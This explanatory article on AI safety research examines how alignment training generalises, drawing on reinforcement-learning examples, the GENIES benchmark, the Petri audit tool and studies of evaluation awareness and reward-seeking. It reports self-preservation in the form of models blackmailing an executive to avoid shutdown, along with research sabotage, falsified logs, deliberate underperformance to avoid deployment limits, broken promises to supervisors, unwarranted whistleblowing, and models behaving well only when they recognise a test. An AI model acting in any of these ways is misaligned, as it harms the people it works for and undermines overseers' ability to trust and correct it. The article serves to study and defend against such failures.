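Only part of the improvement came from refusing more. Refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations, and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday chats. But where neither model refused, the one with the added conversations still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations.

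The gains were also smaller on realistic prompts. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the average gain on them was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The real prompts may have left less room for improvement, or the new behaviour may depend partly on the prompt looking like a test.

Good behaviour also does not seem to be a single quantity. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on two different alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of 0.107, which is higher than expected by chance but far too low to predict one score from another.

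### Safety training in chats and behaviour with tools

The move from chat to tools has caused problems. In an Anthropic test, a model managing email for a fictional company learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the training meant to make Claude 4 harmless had consisted of chats without tools. Such training had worked for models that people mainly used for chatting.

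In one transcript, the model called blackmail an "ethical gray area" but went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing the goal in its instructions. It saw the ethical problem but failed to restrain itself.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misbehaviour. The training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, another part of training might have spread it, or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation. Much fiction portrays AI systems that behave badly, and the model may have treated the test as the start of such a story. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

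They also point out that better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, which kept falling during reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that safety training helps, but weaker evidence about what caused the misbehaviour. The reinforcement learning runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so training on coding or other skills could also have contributed.

### Varying the training situations

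If the feedback fits two rules, the most direct remedy is to add situations where the rules call for different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. This added very little incentive to seek the coin. An agent that ignored it would still collect 99 per cent of the available reward if it hit randomly placed coins about 55 per cent of the time, as *CoinRun*'s baseline did. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

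A little variety in training is not always enough for an agent to learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese. The agent kept heading for the top right corner even when the cheese's position varied slightly around that corner during training. It relied on location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large area.

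Training also has to vary the right features. CoinRun generated new levels with different obstacles, but the agent still learned the wrong goal because the coin was always in the same place. In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. To prevent this, a developer would have had to foresee that the colour and shape might not always appear together.

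Variety in the training data may explain some of the difference Kirk and colleagues found between demonstrations and RLHF. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that models trained on demonstrations often fail to generalise because the instructions in the data never change. With varied instructions and worked reasoning, training on demonstrations matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model. When a problem has $K$ possible answers, training on demonstrations generalises to answers that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the examples. With a thousand possible answers, the threshold is about 14 per cent, so at most six answers can meet it. Neither result concerns safety, but both suggest that the data matters at least as much as the training method.

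Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to existing safety chats used to train Claude. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools didn't help with any of them. Misbehaviour in tests like the blackmail scenario fell faster with the modified chats than with the plain ones. The effect was small, but the modified chats resembled the tests only superficially.

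### Training on reasons as well as examples

Developers can also try to influence which rule the model learns from the same examples. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas similar to their tests, using only responses in which it behaved well. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

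| Added training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| Advice to users, a tenth as much text as the first set of dilemmas | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final rewrite | 19% |

Training on examples of good behaviour did little, even though they closely resembled the tests, while similar examples that included reasons helped much more. The result for the advice data is the most encouraging because that data differed from the tests, in which the model had to use tools to act on a dilemma of its own. The model trained on the advice data also did best in a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests had mostly fixed the tested behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that training, almost never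 resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

In the final rewrite, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, most of the benefit disappeared, as the last row of the table shows. This complicates the explanation, because the rewrite may have improved the reasons, changed the advice itself, or both, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

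Li and colleagues used another test of misbehaviour by AI agents facing replacement to compare training on reasons with training on examples. They first trained models on documents that explained how to think about shutdown and why good ends don't justify harmful means, then on ordinary chats that showed the intended behaviour. The misbehaviour rate of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 68 to 5 per cent, and that of Qwen3-32B from 54 to 7. Chats with written reasoning but no documents brought the rates down only to 48 and 14 per cent. Neither the documents nor the chats, used alone, came close to the combined result.

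They also tested what the documents should contain. One version stated five rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third broke them into many more detailed rules. Both longer versions led to better behaviour than the five bare rules did. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20 per cent of cases. The detailed rules reduced this to 12 per cent and the explanations to 2 per cent.

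A developer can teach a model to apply whatever principles appear in the prompt, instead of building principles into the model. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained models this way and tested them on principles they had not seen, including professional standards in finance and medicine, fields missing from the training data. The trained models followed the new principles better than models given the same principles as ordinary instructions, and seriously violated them less often.

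The advantage of reasons may shrink as the number of examples grows. When Li and colleagues increased the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3 almost stopped misbehaving after training on chats with written reasoning, without the documents. Adding the documents had achieved a similar result with about a tenth as many chats, but with 80,000 the test was too easy to show whether they still helped. Kutasov and colleagues would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

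## Testing whether aligned behaviour generalises

Suppose a developer has used ordinary chats to train a model to admit its mistakes. If it gives a runner the wrong pace and then notices, it now tells her. The developer wants to know whether the model will also admit mistakes as a coding agent, when it works alone for an hour and then reports on what it has done.

### Building the test

The developer first needs a definition of the behaviour that a stranger could apply to a transcript. For example, "If the model made a mistake that affects the result, its final report mentions the mistake before anyone asks" is usable, but "honest about mistakes" is too loose. The developer can guarantee a mistake in every task by starting the model halfway through a job whose earlier steps already contain one.

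A model can also fail because it did not detect the mistake. The developer can check for this as with the runner's chest pain, by asking the model about the mistake directly in a separate copy of each transcript.

The developer then lists the features that may vary, such as the user, language, tone, tools, task length and stakes. With four languages and three options for each other feature, there are 972 combinations. A few dozen well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of options at least once, but they may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

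Training should leave out whole categories, in this case all coding tasks, because holding out single prompts would leave very similar prompts in the training data, as it does with reward models. Finally, the developer runs the same test on the model from before the honesty training. An even better comparison is a copy given an equal amount of ordinary training, like the one Jagadeesh and colleagues used.

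The numbers in this table are invented. They show how often the model reports its mistake, with 200 tasks in each category.

| Category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chats (used in training) | 52% | 92% |
| Coding, short task | 50% | 84% |
| Coding, instructions in Spanish | 48% | 80% |
| Coding, user new to programming | 46% | 78% |
| Coding, angry user | 44% | 70% |
| Coding, task with 40 steps | 40% | 66% |
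| Coding, mistake that deletes customer records | 48% | 36% |
| Average of the six coding categories | 46% | 69% |

After training, the model scores 23 points lower on honesty in coding than in chats, but 6 points of that gap existed before training. Training raised honesty by 40 points in chats and 23 in coding, so a little over half of the gain carried over to coding.

The average obscures the model's low honesty in the deleted-records category, where it is 56 points less honest than in chats and training has made it 12 points less honest. Weighting the categories by how often they occur would obscure this further. If deleted records make up 1 per cent of coding tasks and the other five categories are equally common, the weighted average is 75 per cent.

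However, the lowest of several scores is partly due to chance. If the true rate were 69 per cent in all six coding categories, the lowest score would typically be about 65 per cent with 200 tasks per category, and about 56 per cent with 20. The 12-point fall is about two and a half standard errors, which would be good evidence if the category had been chosen in advance, but is weaker evidence when the category is picked as the worst of six. The developer should write new tasks about deleted records and test both models again. Tasks built from one template also give less evidence than the same number of independent tasks, as do repeated labels from one annotator.

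### GENIES and its paired datasets

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built an early systematic set of such tests for reward models. They wanted to know whether a reward model trained on answers that people can check would also judge answers that people can't. Nobody can measure that directly, so they looked for similar shifts from training to test data where the right answers are known. They made 69 pairs of datasets, each with a source for training and a target for testing.

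| What changes | Example of a source | Its target |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming | US history |
| Difficulty | Easy visual puzzles | Hard visual puzzles |
| Quality | Code with one bug against code with four or more | Better code |
| Language | Ordinary instructions | Instructions that require answers in Spanish |
| Context | Maths questions | Writing maths exam questions |
| A misleading cue | The better response is shorter | The better response is longer |
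| An unwanted persona | Ordinary instructions | Instructions that come with a bribe to disobey them |

For each pair, they measured three accuracies on the target. $S$ is the accuracy of a reward model trained only on the source, and $T$ is the best accuracy they could get by training the same base model on the target, or on a version of it without misleading cues. $Z$ is the accuracy of a rule that needs no training, which picks whichever response the language model finds more predictable. From these they calculated

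$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S-Z}{T}.$$

Elicitation separates a failure to generalise from a lack of ability. Differential elicitation also removes what the base model would have got right anyway.

Many of the results looked excellent. A reward model based on LLaMA-30B and trained on programming was right about US history 84 per cent of the time, with an elicitation score of 87 per cent. But when Clymer and colleagues trained the same base model on ordinary instructions and then offered $100 for disobeying an instruction, the reward model often preferred the disobedient response. It also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. It averaged 66 per cent accuracy across all the targets, but agreed with the untrained rule 70 per cent of the time. It had apparently learned to prefer responses that resemble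 ordinary internet text, which usually coincides with following instructions.

Larger models generalised better across shifts in features such as skill or difficulty. On average, they did no better on the tests with misleading cues and unwanted personas, which Clymer and colleagues designed to expose particular wrong rules that a model might have learned.

The final benchmark contains 15 of the harder pairs. Matching $T$ on all of them would give a differential elicitation of 48 per cent, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved only 4 per cent. The best method, mass mean shift, achieved 12 per cent. It judges responses by the difference between the model's average internal representations of good and bad ones. It was still close to guessing, or worse, on six of the 15 pairs. When the training and test data were of the same kind, ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate, at 94 per cent against 86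 per cent for mass mean shift, so a developer who compared them only on familiar data would have picked the method that generalised less well.

The 2023 models in these tests chose between a clearly good and a clearly bad response, and Clymer and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to models that write their own responses. Their method of choosing targets is still useful. Changing the language or the user's mood may never show whether a model learned the intended rule or a rival one, so a test also needs categories in which a suspected rival gives the wrong answer. In the invented example, suppose graders had spotted every mistake in the training chats. "Admit what a grader could find" would then fit the training as well as "admit mistakes", so the developer should add coding tasks to the test with mistakes that no grader or user would find.

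### One model across unlike tests

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues studied training meant to stop models from covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. They built a wide set of tests for language-model agents, all concerned with deception but different in almost every other way. In one, an agent records values above a legal limit and faces penalties unless it falsifies the logs. In another, the agent learns that a high score on a set of questions will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform. A third gives the agent an impossible programming task and checks whether it claims success.

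OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares the company's reasoning model o3 before its safety training and at release. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent in the log test, but rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent in the test with the incentive to underperform. The average of the two fell from about 48 to 6 per cent, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the increase. Some of the released model's reasoning suggested that it underperformed to avoid restrictions on its deployment or abilities, and the behaviour persisted through many changes to the test.

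### Audits in which one model tests another

Researchers can write only so many scenarios by hand. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a free tool for automated audits, gives much of this work to language models:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction in plain language. One seed has the auditor pose as a hospital administrator. The model under test will find a memo about shutting down AI systems that recommend expensive treatments, and a settings file that controls its monitoring.
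2. An auditor model invents the rest of the scenario. It writes the background instructions, plays the user and makes up what each tool returns. If the conversation leads nowhere, it can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
3. A judge model picks out quotations from the transcript and then scores it on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user or trying to avoid shutdown.
4. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the seed.

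Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds. It ran each seed with five different auditor models, which produced 555 transcripts for each model tested. The audits found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse. Some models also tried to report companies for wrongdoing when the conduct was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A test with only genuine wrongdoing would have missed this behaviour. Anthropic suggests that these models were playing a part in what looked like a story about a cover-up.

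Coverage still depends on people, because Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. The scores also mean little on their own. If only ten of the 111 seeds gave a model a reason to deceive, a model that deceived in all ten would still get a low average deception score. Comparing models on the same seeds is more informative.

These comparisons are fair only if the judge treats the models alike. Anthropic used the same five models as judges and found that GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower scores for misalignment than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with those judges about other companies' models. Another judge, o4-mini, tended to give either 1 or 10 out of 10 and scored worrying transcripts too low. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10 per cent of transcripts, and one is from the same family as the judge. If the judge misses 30 per cent of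 that model's cases and 10 per cent of the other's, it will report rates of 7 and 9 per cent.

Anthropic reduced the problem by averaging across judges. Averaging does not remove mistakes that all the judges share, as is also true of ensembles of reward models, so researchers also need to read a sample of transcripts, including some that the judges rated harmless. The auditor can also distort results, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as auditor, confused itself with the model under test in about 10 per cent of its transcripts.

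### Models that recognise a test

The most serious threat to all these tests is that a model may recognise them and behave well only there. Let $q$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $b_1$ its rate of misbehaviour in those tests and $b_0$ its rate in the others. The test then reports

$$b_{\text{test}} = (1-q)\,b_0 + q\,b_1.$$

Suppose the model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 8 per cent. If it recognises 80 per cent, the rate is 2 per cent. A comparison with the earlier model would show a large improvement even though behaviour in real use had not changed.

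Such a rise in recognition is realistic. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a smaller rise in o3 during a training stage that included no alignment tasks. The rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on alignment tests but stayed at zero on ability tests.

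A model may recognise more than it writes in its reasoning, so Li and colleagues asked directly. They showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They then calculated how often each model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. The newest model in each company's family did best, so models released since then may do better still.

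These figures measure what models can recognise when asked, which is probably more than they notice unprompted. Using the same questions for every model lowered some models' figures by up to 8 points. The source of the real transcripts also affected the figures, because all the models tended to judge conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini.

Models also don't necessarily behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that spoken awareness has a limited effect on behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that only five of 25 models had a gap in compliance of more than 1 per cent. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3's remarks about being in a test causally affected how often it misbehaved, and Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers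 changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to test awareness. The effect therefore has to be measured for each model and test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

### Models that aim for what the grader rewards

Recognising a test is one form of what Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, which is reasoning about scoring or oversight from outside the scenario's story. In the impossible programming task, o3 metagamed in 62.1 per cent of cases before its safety training and in 58.3 per cent at release. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and the misbehaviour fell too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for its own sake or had stopped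 writing such reasoning down.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a test for reward-seeking that does not rely on the model's written reasoning. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes a grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores or monitors the model. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one act alike. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

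They did this by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked as well, because models sometimes treat such a statement as a trap. Changing only one belief would not have worked either. A model that reads that graders like a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. So the documents set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style $f$ and the other party prefers the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

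$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite}).$$

A large positive gap means that the model's behaviour favours the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the behaviour of the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this training had not fully worked, which is plausible but still leaves the check only partly successful.

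They then tested o3 at different stages of its capabilities training, before any safety training. As this training progressed, the model increasingly sided with the grader about coding style, but its choices between other parties changed little. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

The same method gave a more worrying result for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

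| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the late stage, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader rewarded. A second test, based on the falsified logs, showed the same pattern. The gap also grew in models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tasks. For one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on a coding-style test rose from 33 to 86 points.

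The released o3 may behave differently, because all these stages came before its safety training. The documents also affect behaviour in ways unrelated to graders. At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model more honest, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore more reliable than either rate alone.

Højmark and colleagues report that the anti-scheming training in Schoen and colleagues' study generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. If this result holds more widely, varying the training situations may not be enough to make aligned behaviour generalise, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will do well in all of them.

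### Designs that are harder to recognise

One approach is to remove clues that a conversation is a test. Anthropic's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats, and some scenarios had dates from before the end of the model's training data. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's turns and sends it back for rewriting if it looks unrealistic. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds to include more background detail. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced awareness of the test by a median of 47.3 per cent. If a model had mentioned the test in 40 per cent of transcripts, a reduction of that size would leave about 21 per cent.

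A test of whether a model misuses power has to give it unusual power, which may itself make the model suspect a test. Making the temptation less obvious can also make the results misleading. Anthropic found that some models took fewer drastic actions in the more realistic scenarios, apparently because they did not notice the opportunity. A developer who did not read the transcripts might have mistaken this for restraint.

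Another approach is to build the audit from real materials. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor system prompts, tool descriptions and codebases from real deployments. The average score for how hard the transcripts were to distinguish from real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the rate of cheating on tasks did not change significantly. Perhaps recognising the test had little effect on this kind of cheating, or the more realistic transcripts were still too easy to recognise as tests. Anthropic has since released Dish, an add-on that can run audits inside the software that surrounds a model in real use. It has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

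OpenAI's deployment simulation takes real conversations and has an unreleased model write new responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, before the outcome was known, and also checked it on three earlier releases. The estimates were informative and better than those from conversations chosen to be difficult. OpenAI also reports that models seemed unable to tell the simulated conversations from real ones.

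Testing a model on past conversations is the most direct answer to the problem of recognition. It is weakest for agents, because the simulation has to invent what tools return, which OpenAI's researchers identify as a central difficulty. The earlier turns also come from an older model, and Li and colleagues found that traces of that model's style remained even when they replaced the last nine messages. Past conversations can't include uses that people haven't thought of. Few outside evaluators have access to a company's private traffic, and *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations can take its place.

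Højmark and colleagues' method compares two copies of a model that face the same tasks with different beliefs, so the test doesn't have to be hidden so completely. If both copies recognise a test but only one breaks its promise, recognition alone can't explain the difference. The method requires access to the model's training, so it mainly suits developers and their partners. Evaluators without such access can at least follow Li and colleagues' advice to report how recognisable a test is along with its results.

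### What a passed test supports

Suppose the model in the invented example improves until it reports its mistake in all of 300 new tasks about deleted records. If the tasks are independent and the model behaves the same way in real use, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such tasks. A failure rate just below 1 per cent would still mean almost 10,000 hidden mistakes in a million tasks.

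Situations that nobody listed are harder to test. If the developer drew 20 categories at random from all those the model will be used in, and the model passed in every one, it could still fail in up to 14 per cent of categories, at 95 per cent confidence. In practice, the draw is never random because people list the categories they can think of. The test results therefore can't be used to estimate the failure rate in the categories they missed.

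A test can still support an argument about which rule the model has learned. If the model reports mistakes that nobody would find, and keeps doing so after learning that graders reward reports that admit no mistakes, then the rule "admit what a grader could find" no longer explains its behaviour. The rule "admit mistakes" does explain it, and a model following that rule would be honest in many situations outside the test. This argument excludes only the rival rules that have been tested, so each newly proposed rival needs a new test.

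A model that does well on one set of tests may still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests that Claude 4 had failed, but its researchers still found concerning behaviour when they explored a broad range of other simulated deployments. Developers can look for such failures before release by asking people who had no part in the training to write new categories of test after training ends. Each category can serve this purpose only once. If the developer trains on it to fix a failure, the next test needs categories that are new to the model.
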